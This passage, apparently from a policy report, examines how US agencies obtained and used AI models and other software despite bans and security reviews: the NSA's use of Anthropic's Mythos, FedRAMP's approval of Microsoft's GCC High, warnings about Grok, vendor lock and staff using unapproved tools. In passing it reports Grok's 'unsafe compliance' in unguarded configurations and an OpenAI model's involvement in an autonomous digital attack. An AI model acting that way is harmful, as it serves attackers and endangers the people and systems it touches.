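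The budget office seems to be preparing for civilian use too. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet officials that the office was developing safeguards with Anthropic and the intelligence community, according to *NSA Runs Anthropic's Mythos AI Despite Pentagon's Supply-Chain Risk Label*. The office would clear a modified Mythos for more agencies only after the safeguards were ready, but the NSA had started using Mythos without waiting for them.

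Senior White House approval became public in May. The Decoder reports that Wiles had personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the NSA, and that the two sides were finalising a contract for classified work. Digital Today dates the original New York Times report to 23 May. The contract would reportedly prohibit the NSA from using the model to process Americans' data, and it left out the phrase "any lawful use". The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing that phrase and insisting on a similar limit. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

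If the report is right, the NSA's case matches the earlier prediction for adoption with consent from above. But the report does not show that Wiles made the first decision. The NSA may have started on its own authority in April and obtained her approval once the arrangement needed a contract, in which case she ratified the breach of the blacklist rather than ordering it. In August, Defense One described the NSA as having "carveouts" with Anthropic, but did not report that anyone had signed the contract.

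### Whether a ban on purchases covers a tool nobody bought

Section 3252 is a minor obstacle. It authorises the Secretary to take "covered procurement actions", and the Pentagon's regulations extend it to items "purchased for inclusion" in a national security system. Free access does not obviously fit either phrase, and Judge Lin had already suspended the designation made under that section.

Section 4713 applied to the NSA in April, but the actions that Judge Katsas listed under it concern contracts and subcontracts. Free access usually comes with terms of use, which are a kind of contract, so whether the designation covered such access may depend on whether a procurement requires payment. If it does, the designation did not prohibit the NSA from accepting free access to Mythos.

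For a tool that is truly free, the narrow reading, that the law restricts only purchases, is probably better. Congress described the danger and the remedies separately, and the remedies are about buying. There is still a good argument against this reading, because a hostile supplier would waive its fee to get onto a classified network, so a law that stopped only paid products would be easy to evade. The definition of supply chain risk also doesn't mention price. A court could reject the narrow reading.

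The removal order from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was a bigger obstacle. It covered Anthropic's products on "all DoW systems and networks", however they got there. In April the removal deadline was still months away, but the order can hardly have allowed new installations. Davies could have granted the NSA an exemption, and finding flaws in classified networks might well have met her conditions, but nobody has reported that she did. The NSA may instead have used Mythos through a service on somebody else's computers, in which case the model would never have been on a Pentagon network, even if the software it was examining was.

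A paid contract would fall squarely under Section 4713. The section lets the Secretary exclude a supplier but does not clearly require him to do so every time, so Hegseth could presumably allow one contract. Approval from Wiles, the President's chief of staff, would not be enough by itself, because the power belongs to the head of the agency. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a short summary of the report on the embedded engineers, calls the arrangement "legally murky", which seems fair. The NSA may have broken no statute, but it is hard to see how it followed Davies's order unless it had an exemption or kept the model off its own networks.

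### What the agencies heard from above

An agency asking whether it could use Mythos would have found support for almost any answer in what senior officials said and did.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Wiles and Bessent | Discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos |
| 1 May | Michael | Said that Anthropic was still blacklisted |
| 23 May | Wiles | Had approved supply to the NSA, according to the New York Times |
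| June | The White House | Directed defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available without delay |
| By 13 June | The administration | Imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models |
| 2 September | Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary | Said "We trust Anthropic" |
| 3 September | Michael | Said that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk |

Michael tried to reconcile the positions by telling CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*. He said the government had to strengthen its networks against a model so good at finding flaws. This argument only partly separates the danger from the supplier, since the quickest way to learn which flaws Mythos could find was to ask Anthropic for access to it.

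The June directive worsened the conflict between orders. It told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry, which the NSA could read literally as an instruction to use Mythos. It also encouraged them to use several suppliers rather than depend on one. That advice is compatible with the blacklist, but an agency cannot easily diversify if the other suppliers' models will not run on its computers.

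Civilian agencies wanted Mythos and asked for clear rules on using it, but the White House gave them none, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The article appeared on 10 June, more than ten weeks after the injunction had removed the legal bar. The President's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products no longer had any force, but he had never withdrawn it, and a cautious official might prefer to wait for confirmation that it no longer applied. In Matland's terms, the original order had been clear, and the courts and the White House had made it ambiguous. The NSA went ahead despite the ambiguity, while many civilian agencies apparently responded by asking for guidance.

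In September Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". Michael publicly contradicted him the next day. Curi attributes part of the earlier hostility to personality clashes with Amodei, and reports that Anthropic had been giving another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in its dealings with the White House. If replacing the negotiator helped restore trust, the distrust had little to do with the software. But Lutnick ran the Commerce Department, and his opinion did not change the Pentagon's rules.

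### When the government cut off the supply

In June the NSA lost some of its access because of an order aimed at foreign nationals. The administration told Anthropic to prevent them from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos that the company had just released widely. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but disabled both models for every customer. The company presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

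Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model. A second source thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The official who had corrected Warner said that the agency's red teams had also lost Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Moon's (2026) *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reports that by 27 June Anthropic had permission to restore access for selected organisations. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had affected the NSA.

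The export order depended on one company, whereas the blacklist required dozens of components and thousands of contractors to act. The company's position was like that of the single administrator who decides for everybody on the shared platform in the earlier example of 40 components. Analysts' deadlines and their preference for Mythos made no difference to whether the order worked. A government can therefore quickly stop an agency from using a model by going to the supplier, provided that the supplier obeys and runs the model itself.

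The second condition is a serious limit because Anthropic cannot shut down a model it has already handed over, as the district court found for Claude. This may be why earlier versions of Mythos could remain at the NSA. Claude would also have remained in the Maven targeting system under a similar order. Cutting off the source works best on the newest models while their developer still runs them, and less well once a model has been copied onto a customer's own network.

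It is also a blunt method. In trying to keep foreigners away from the models, the administration took one away from its own codebreakers and network defenders. The security experts who wrote to the government in June argued that removing the best defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. Officials relented for some customers within about two weeks, and they would probably have faced less pressure if fewer important users had lost the model at once.

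Michael had warned that the military might lose access to an Anthropic model in the middle of its work, and this had now happened to part of the NSA. His worry about dependence was justified for models that the supplier runs. But the administration, not Anthropic, caused the interruption, and a buyer who had accepted all of the Pentagon's contract terms would have been just as exposed to it.

### From customer to overseer

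By the end of the year, the NSA's relationship with Anthropic had grown beyond using one model. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber office, CISA and others. The order prohibits a compulsory licensing system. In August, Defense One could not confirm that the scheme was fully working or that any company had supplied a model through it.

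In practice, the agency may have had more power than the order suggests, and the voluntary scheme may not have been fully voluntary. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or his sources, so the claim is hard to check.

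Cryptography brought the agency and the company even closer. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. The NSA brought forward a public warning to organisations to upgrade their encryption.

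On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat, and the newest standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The White House circulated the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The request may have come from elsewhere in the administration, in which case both accounts would be accurate.

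Talking to Anthropic about its research does not breach the designation, because it is not a procurement. It also gives the NSA a reason to stay on good terms with the company, apart from buying or using its models. The agency can examine a finished product by itself, but it learns about unpublished mathematics early only if Anthropic chooses to share it.

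## Buying without competition or a full risk review

The NSA apparently received Mythos without paying for it, so nobody there had to approve a purchase. Agencies buy most of their software, and the buying process gives officials several chances to reject a risky supplier. Officials can lawfully skip many of these chances, and agencies have repeatedly ended up with products that the government's own experts had warned about.

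### Where officials check a supplier

A purchase begins when a unit writes down what it needs. A contracting officer then chooses a way to buy it, normally inviting competing offers, and checks that the government has not excluded the supplier. A designation under Section 3252 or Section 4713 takes effect at this point. The contract sets out the supplier's duties on security, data and upgrades. After delivery, engineers test the product inside the system it will be part of, and a senior official decides whether to grant an authorisation to operate. Somebody should keep monitoring the product after that, because every update changes it.

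Rejecting a product gets harder at each step. Before awarding the contract, the agency can choose another product. By the time the senior official sees the test results, the agency has spent the money and the unit is waiting for the tool.

In 2019 the Pentagon relied heavily on security checks made after purchase, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Management of the Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). Its policy was for managers to deal with a commercial product's security risks after they had bought it and built it into a system. The policy also focused on whole systems rather than their parts, although a Pentagon security official estimated that 70 to 80% of those parts were ordinary commercial products.

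### Six shorter routes

| Route | How it works | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Sole-source procurement | An officer explains in writing why only one supplier will do, or why the need is too urgent for competition | Comparison with other products |
| Other transaction agreement | The Pentagon pays for a prototype outside most purchasing regulations, and may order production without a new competition if it held one for the prototype | Standard contract clauses, and often a second competition |
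| Purchase card | Staff buy commercial goods below a set price limit with a government payment card | Any terms except price and delivery |
| Reseller or marketplace | An agency orders from a list, on terms that another office has agreed | The buyer's own look at the manufacturer |
| Prime contractor's product | A contractor picks a model and builds it into what it sells | The government's choice of supplier |
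| Trial at a nominal price | Agencies get a product for a token fee for a limited time | Price comparison, and a budget request that might prompt questions |

On paper, all six still require an authorisation to operate. What they remove is mostly the earlier scrutiny, when refusing would have been cheap.

In July 2025, the Pentagon made awards to four AI companies, including Anthropic, which described its award as a prototype other transaction agreement. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the work concerned key national security missions, so these prototypes were close to real use from the start. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf objected in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DoD forges ahead* that an independent assessment had always been a "core requirement of military and safety-critical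 systems". The Pentagon and its cloud provider did test Claude before putting it into operational use, so her objection applies better to how the Pentagon chose the companies than to what later ran on its classified networks.

When a model is sold as part of a larger product, the contracting officer may never compare it with competing models. The military used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir in the operation to capture Maduro, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Palantir, whose software the Pentagon had chosen, had selected the model.

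The General Services Administration (GSA) keeps a schedule of suppliers from which agencies can order on agreed terms. A listing mainly settles price and terms and leaves the buyer to judge the risk, though it can look like an endorsement. xAI, the maker of Grok, announced its place on the schedule on the same day as its Pentagon award (Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Grok had been in the news shortly before for praising Hitler. GSA has since added a standard clause for AI purchases, which some commenters welcomed while worrying about how it would work in practice (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). Such a clause can bind the seller but is no substitute for testing the product.

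Contract terms matter more for AI than for printers. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) notes that the rules for military AI increasingly come from the Pentagon's contracts with technology companies rather than from laws. If staff buy an AI system on terms that cover only price and delivery, its use isn't subject to any rules set by contract.

Agencies can also get a new model through a product that is already approved. In August 2026, they gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP approval. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of the company's advanced models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The Pentagon, by contrast, retested each new version of Claude for its classified networks.

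The cheapest offers are the hardest to evaluate in the usual way. GSA (2025) announced in September 2025 that any agency could start using Grok at once, at 42 cents for 18 months, with xAI engineers to help set it up. GSA described subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and Pentagon security standards as an "upgrade path", which suggests that the basic offer did not meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic had each charged a dollar for similar deals. GSA staff told Wired that such a fee amounted to a gift, and one said it "wasn't even clear who to send the $1 to or how" (*US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*). *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares these offers to the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the Biden administration after a series of cyberattacks. A supplier can charge almost nothing for a trial if it expects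 agencies to find the product hard to give up.

### The 2019 audit of purchase cards

The inspector general's team began examining the security of military drones in March 2018. In May it found a problem serious enough to report to the Secretary of Defense immediately, and it later widened the audit to commercial technology in general. It concentrated on purchase cards because buying such technology with them had become much easier after Congress and the Pentagon raised the limit for a single purchase from $3,500 to as much as $10,000 between July 2017 and August 2018.

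The auditors found that cardholders using Army and Air Force contracts for computer equipment spent at least $32.8 million on products with known security risks in the 2018 financial year.

| Product | Quantity | Cost | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexmark printers | Over 8,000 | Over $30 million | 20 listed flaws and alleged links to the Chinese state |
| Lenovo products | 1,573 | About $2.2 million | Repeated government warnings since 2006 |
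| GoPro cameras | 117 | Just under $98,000 | Flaws that could let an outsider watch live video |

The audit's total is a minimum because the auditors left out the Navy, which tracked its purchases by hand, and some Army buyers bypassed the system that recorded purchases. The audit also has no figure for all card purchases of technology, so it cannot show what proportion was risky.

Lenovo is the clearest example of warnings that had little effect. The State Department banned the Chinese company's computers from its classified networks in 2006. The Department of Homeland Security warned of spyware on them in 2015, and the intelligence staff of the Joint Chiefs warned of spying in 2016. The Pentagon ordered its own assessment in 2018, while the Army and Air Force were still buying Lenovo products. Lenovo products were also on the Pentagon's list of approved network equipment, because the agency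 that tested products for the list did not consider supply chain risks.

Most cardholders were probably unaware of the danger. Many lacked the security clearance to read the Pentagon's reports on risky products, and nobody had trained or required them to look for public warnings. The Pentagon had a centre for testing commercial hardware and software, but units did not have to use it or follow its advice, and the centre did not have to share its results.

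The Lexmark figure, over 90% of the total, is open to dispute. Lexmark wrote in its *Response to Report DODIG-2019-106* (2023) that the auditors had relied on a private firm's report, misread it and never contacted the company. It said it had fixed all 20 flaws before the audit and that at least four competitors had more on the same public list. This is a fair point, since a company that reports its flaws promptly will look worse on such a list than one that hides them. Lexmark acknowledged having foreign investors, but said an agreement with the Pentagon and Homeland Security kept them away from its code and customer data. The inspector general's office attached the letter to its report without comment. If Lexmark is right, less than $2.8 million of the audit's total remains, but the weaknesses in the buying process are the same.

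The auditors identified nine products or manufacturers that Congress, the Pentagon or another agency eventually banned, and found no purchases of any of them after the bans. Pentagon units had bought surveillance cameras from two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, despite a State Department warning in May 2017, but stopped when Congress banned them in August 2018. Within the limits of the data, formal bans stopped purchases where warnings had not. A buyer or an ordering system can block a banned product or manufacturer by name, but to act on a warning, the buyer has to find it, understand it and weigh it against a convenient purchase.

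The inspector general recommended putting one organisation in charge of choosing which commercial products to test and blocking dangerous ones across the Pentagon. The department's response did not address the specifics, so the inspector general left those recommendations unresolved. Officials did agree to require a risk review before purchase, to train cardholders and to add supply chain risk to the tests for the approved list.

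The inspector general also wanted the Pentagon to use its power to exclude suppliers more often. By October 2018, the Pentagon had used the law that is now Section 3252 only once, against a backup product. The auditors said that if the law was too narrow, the Pentagon should ask Congress for a wider one. They closed this recommendation because the SECURE Technology Act of December 2018 had already granted the wider power. That act contains Section 4713, which Hegseth later used against Anthropic. The auditors were concerned about products with known flaws, which cardholders were buying without any check.

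### Microsoft's government cloud

FedRAMP reviewers spent years questioning GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud office software for sensitive government data. They then authorised it, largely because so many agencies were already using it. ProPublica reconstructed the case from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

FedRAMP is supposed to review a product once so that every agency can rely on the result. Its small team could not keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed products themselves first. The Justice Department did this with GCC High and deployed it in early 2020. That put the product on FedRAMP's marketplace as "in process", and other agencies could use it while FedRAMP's review was pending.

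The FedRAMP team received the application in April 2020 and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted. When Microsoft said this was too difficult, the reviewers asked for diagrams of the email service alone. They never got what they considered a complete answer. According to a former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had paid to assess the product told FedRAMP privately that they also had trouble getting the information. One of them, Kratos, denies approving anything it could not fully vet.

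FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft to start again. The Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side at a meeting that December. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team reviewed only two of the many services and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But refusing authorisation would have affected the agencies that already had the product. On 26 December 2024 FedRAMP authorised it, with conditions and a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

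Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". Rogers, whom Microsoft hired in 2025, stands by the Justice Department's evaluation, and the company denies any connection between that decision and her job. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but says it has since strengthened the programme's oversight.

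Bergin's complaint may explain some of the delay, but the reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided the same kind of detail. The second team set the diagrams aside and still lacked confidence in the product. Neither team could tell whether GCC High was secure, which is a good reason not to approve a system for sensitive data.

The rules let the agencies use a product while it was under review, so they did not break a ban when they overrode the warning. The position of defence contractors was less clear. The Pentagon required the cloud products they used to meet FedRAMP standards. Microsoft sold GCC High as meeting those standards, but some contractors worried that they were out of compliance.

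The Microsoft case also makes the FedRAMP approvals that Claude received in June 2025 weaker evidence of its security. Reviewers may grant a FedRAMP authorisation because they are satisfied, or because they see no practical way to refuse. GSA now says that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide.

### Grok

Government reviewers had doubts about Grok before the Pentagon bought it. In November 2024, the NSA conducted a classified review of several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The review discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue it under President Biden,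 partly because xAI had done too little adversarial testing of its model.

That office gave xAI its contract in July 2025. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), a former Pentagon contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere", although other companies had been under consideration for months. GSA then offered Grok to the whole government but kept it off USAi, its platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. By February 2026, officials had been told to put xAI's logo on USAi, and the logo appeared there without the model.

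A GSA team studying AI sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety failures, which the team said reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, according to Futurism. The Pentagon's responsible AI team also sent memos up the chain of command, and its chief, Matthew Johnson, left in February, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. These warnings came before the Pentagon agreed that month to let Grok into classified systems, according to the Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

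Officials defended both decisions. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had followed its procedures and rigorously evaluated Grok. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and did not discuss the warnings. In a 15 March letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether anyone had formally tested and evaluated Grok and what the Pentagon had done about each concern (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

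Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the NSA's review is still secret. The review was 15 months old by the time of the classified agreement, and xAI had released newer models since. The GSA report was more recent, but it described the model without guardrails, which the government could add. Some officials also found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games. These points don't disprove the warnings, but the Pentagon may have had an answer to some of them.

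By 31 August, Grok was on GenAI.mil and approved for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). That approval concerns how a cloud service stores and protects data, not whether someone can manipulate the model with false information, which was one of the reviewers' main worries.

The Grok case also involved an overridden warning, since nobody had banned the model. Branch (2025) goes further in *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, arguing that GSA broke the government's binding rules on AI safety and neutrality by offering it. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that was urging the White House budget office to withdraw Grok, and the argument depends on a reading of those rules that GSA evidently did not share.

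Four days after news outlets reported the classified agreement with xAI, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk. Press coverage suggests that the Pentagon's reviewers had worried more about xAI than about Anthropic. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic refused, and whether a company accepted those terms predicted the Pentagon's decisions better than the security reviews did.

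### How dependence weakens a later ban

Buying without competition tends to lead to more of the same. The Pentagon often acquires the right to operate and maintain equipment but not the technical data needed to upgrade it. Only the original maker can then do the later work, so it gets the next contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* calls this "vendor lock" and cites a 2006 report in which congressional auditors found that missing data rights had limited the military's plans for the C-17, F-22 and C-130J aircraft. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to avoiding vendor lock with AI. The problem is worse with AI models in one respect, because a customer who cannot retrain a finished model must go back to the developer for every new version.

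The faster routes can also leave out protection against a supplier that stops work. Contracts under the ordinary purchasing regulations include a clause requiring the supplier to keep working during a dispute. Trope argues that this is why Google probably could not have quit Project Maven mid-contract. An other transaction agreement has such a clause only if the Pentagon negotiates one. A contract clause could therefore have partly addressed Emil Michael's fear that Anthropic might withdraw its product in a crisis.

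An office usually has to argue that no other product would meet its needs before it can buy from one supplier without competition. It has to make nearly the same argument to keep the product after a ban, since Davies offered exemptions only where no viable alternative existed. An office that skipped the competition has already written that argument, but it has little evidence about the alternatives because it never tested them.

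Under the decision rule, a ban can stop working as staff come to depend on a product. Suppose the product has only a small advantage, *V* = 2, and the expected penalty for keeping it after a ban is 10. The unit will give it up if the cost of switching, *C*, is below 8. If *C* starts at zero and grows by 0.5 a month as staff build their work around the product, a ban works only during the first 16 months. If staff also use a second product, so that *C* grows by only 0.2 a month, a ban works for 40 months. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a government that wants its bans to work should pay for a second supplier before it needs one.

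Claude's position came more from approvals than from a formal sole-source contract, since for a long time no rival was approved for classified work. Before the designation, defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. The Pentagon has since added suppliers, and one official told Vincent that it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock". That is sensible, but the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier left it less able to be selective about the next, and its hurry to replace Claude gave it a reason to overlook the warnings about Grok.

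The government soon made a similar argument about Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing over pollution from an xAI data centre near Memphis. In June 2026, less than four months after xAI's classified agreement, the Justice Department asked the judge to throw out the case because the military needed the site. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, swore that Grok had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and called the data centre "vital" to national security (Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*). Stanley had an interest in stressing Grok's importance, and other accounts describe Claude as the only language model in Maven at the start of the war.

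### The case for buying quickly

Slow reviews also create security risks. Justice Department officials considered Microsoft's cloud an improvement on their old data centres, and waiting for FedRAMP would have meant using those for another 56 months, the time between the application and the authorisation. Suppose an old system has a 2% chance of a serious breach each month and its replacement has a 1% chance. Over 56 months, the chance of at least one breach is 68% with the old system and 43% with the new one. On these assumptions, waiting for a perfect review is a serious mistake.

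This argument depends on someone knowing that the risk is 1% a month, but FedRAMP's reviewers could not estimate the risk of GCC High. If it had been 3% a month, the chance of a breach would have been 82%, which is worse than not switching. A review's ability to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk matters much more than its length.

Slow reviews also encourage agencies to go around them, as the Justice Department did. The Pentagon says it is moving at "wartime speed" to adopt new tools faster than its enemies adapt. A review that takes longer than the life of a model would be useless to it. GSA told FedScoop that with Grok it was balancing speed and rigour.

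Buying quickly is easiest to justify when the purchase is easy to reverse. An agency can reasonably try a new model on public documents for a few months, with a fixed end date and a second product available. GCC High spread through the Justice Department, other agencies and the defence industry before its review was finished, and by then the reviewers could no longer realistically reject it. Limiting the number of users during the review would have kept rejection possible with little delay.

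FedRAMP now approves products faster, but perhaps mainly because it checks less. ProPublica reports that budget cuts have left the programme with about two dozen employees and $10 million a year, and that it is approving products at a record pace. People who have worked there call it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA now holds that each agency has to judge for itself whether a product is safe enough, but many agencies do not have the staff to do so.

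## Staff who use unapproved tools

Shadow IT is software or devices that staff use for work without the organisation's approval, called shadow AI when the software is an AI tool. Anyone with a phone can use a commercial chatbot for work without a purchase or a review. No public evidence found so far shows that the NSA's use of Mythos was shadow IT, although that would explain how a security agency could use a blacklisted model without a senior official's agreement. The reports describe access through Anthropic's own programme, Anthropic engineers inside the agency, and approval by the White House chief of staff. Central Command's use of Claude in Maven was also official.

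Shadow IT matters more once a ban has taken effect. Staff can still open a product at home after an administrator has removed it from every office computer.

### Why staff go around the approved tools

Staff typically turn to an unapproved tool when a task is urgent, the approved tool is missing or worse than a commercial one, the commercial one is easy to access, and nobody is watching. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) summarises seven earlier reports on Pentagon staff who used outside messaging systems, and in several of them the approved tools were inadequate. Air Force personnel who were moving military supplies to Ukraine through Romania sent official information over public networks from their own devices. Their command had not given them the equipment to do the job any other way, or told them which information was classified.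 At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, some staff used unauthorised video apps and personal laptops because their components were not ready for everyone to work from home.

Some staff had less sympathetic motives for using unapproved tools. The director of the Defense Digital Service, a small technology unit in the Pentagon, used an unauthorised messaging app and condoned his staff's use of it. Four of his 11 subordinates told investigators of a perception that people used the app to avoid public records requests and the rules on keeping records. Providing a better official app will not attract people who use an unapproved one for that reason.

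Other staff may not have known that they were breaking a rule. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2023) found that people could not easily tell which apps on their work phones were approved for official business. Pentagon documents used at least five different words for an approved app. Two components asked to use messaging apps for official work to save on international texts and calls. They received an automatic email that approved the apps for "unmanaged use" without explaining that this meant personal use only.

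The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, managed about 140,000 of these phones and gave their users unrestricted access to public app stores. On one component's phones, the auditors found dating apps, games, and an app from a luxury yacht dealer. They also found two apps from a Chinese drone maker, although the Pentagon had banned the purchase and use of all commercial drones in 2018. An official at one component complained that the component had to request reports from the agency to see what its own staff had downloaded. The Washington Times (2023) reported a similar problem at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where staff could install messaging apps from companies with ties to foreign governments.

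### When a superior has given permission

Some staff who seem to be using unapproved tools on their own initiative have a senior official's permission. In March 2021, the director of the Defense Digital Service issued an authorisation to operate that let staff discuss sensitive unclassified information on an unapproved messaging app. The director also told them to set the app to delete messages automatically, although the rules required the Pentagon to keep such records for at least seven years. The authorisation broke Pentagon policy, but junior employees who followed it had their director's approval.

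A similar case at CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks, became public in January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security had already blocked ChatGPT for its employees when Madhu Gottumukkala joined CISA as acting director in May 2025. According to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, he asked the agency's information office for special access soon after he arrived. That summer he uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, citing four officials who spoke to Politico, reports that the uploads set off internal security alerts and a departmental review.

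CISA said that Gottumukkala's permission was "short-term and limited". Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, wanted to know what the limits were. In a letter to him, Grassley (2026) asked for the reasons for the approval, any guidance that came with it, a list of the documents, and the findings of the review. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files.

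These cases need different remedies from the one in Romania. Equipment would probably have solved most of the Air Force team's problem. Gottumukkala's department already had a block in place, and his agency had lifted it for him, so a narrower permission would have been the useful control, specifying which kinds of document he could upload and when his access ended. If managers mistake an exception like his for shadow AI, they may tighten the rules for everyone who had no exception.

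The Pentagon's procedure for exceptions was confusing. Its instruction on electronic messaging let the heads of components approve outside services but did not say how. An October 2023 memorandum required final approval from the department's chief information security officer, but the version of the instruction issued in March 2025 left out this requirement. The chief information officer's staff agreed with the inspector general that people were confused about who could grant a waiver.

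### The Secretary's messages on Signal

On 15 March 2025, Secretary Hegseth used his personal phone to send details of a coming attack on Houthi forces in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had 19 members, including a journalist whom the President's national security adviser had invited. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that Hegseth had sent the number of manned US aircraft and their strike times two to four hours before the strikes. Some of this information matched an email that Central Command had classified as secret. The inspector general accepted Hegseth's claim that he had the authority to declassify the information. But he had still broken a Pentagon instruction against sending nonpublic information over an unapproved app or using a personal device for official business.

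The Secretary had an official alternative. Staff are on duty at all times to connect him with other senior officials by voice or text, and one of them was with him in a secure room at his home just before and during the strikes. The official channels may have been slower, and the Vice President and the heads of other agencies were already on Signal. A messaging tool is only useful if the people you need to reach also use it, so one department cannot solve this problem alone by buying a better app.

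Nobody in the department outranked Hegseth, so his case differs from the usual one, in which staff hide a tool from their managers. News From The States reported that eight officials told investigators he had created several Signal groups, where he and others allegedly discussed official business. Some of the messages had been automatically deleted, so the inspector general had to rely partly on the transcript published by The Atlantic. Defense One (2025) pointed out that the inspector general's report was not the "TOTAL exoneration" Hegseth's spokesman claimed.

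### DeepSeek

Pentagon staff also used a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek before it was blocked. DeepSeek released a model in late January 2025 that quickly became popular around the world. The company stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China under Chinese law. According to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star, staff connected their work computers to DeepSeek's servers for at least two days before the Pentagon's network agency moved to block the site on a Tuesday evening. On Wednesday, some employees saw a "Website Blocked" notice while others could still reach the site.

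Staff also used DeepSeek without visiting its website. Some military personnel had been downloading an earlier release of its code to their workstations since autumn 2024, and security teams had not objected because they did not realise it came from China. Thousands more used DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that, according to its founder, did not connect them directly to Chinese servers. Blocking the website stopped staff from sending data to China through it but left the downloaded code in place, and some of the services then tried to find and delete that code.

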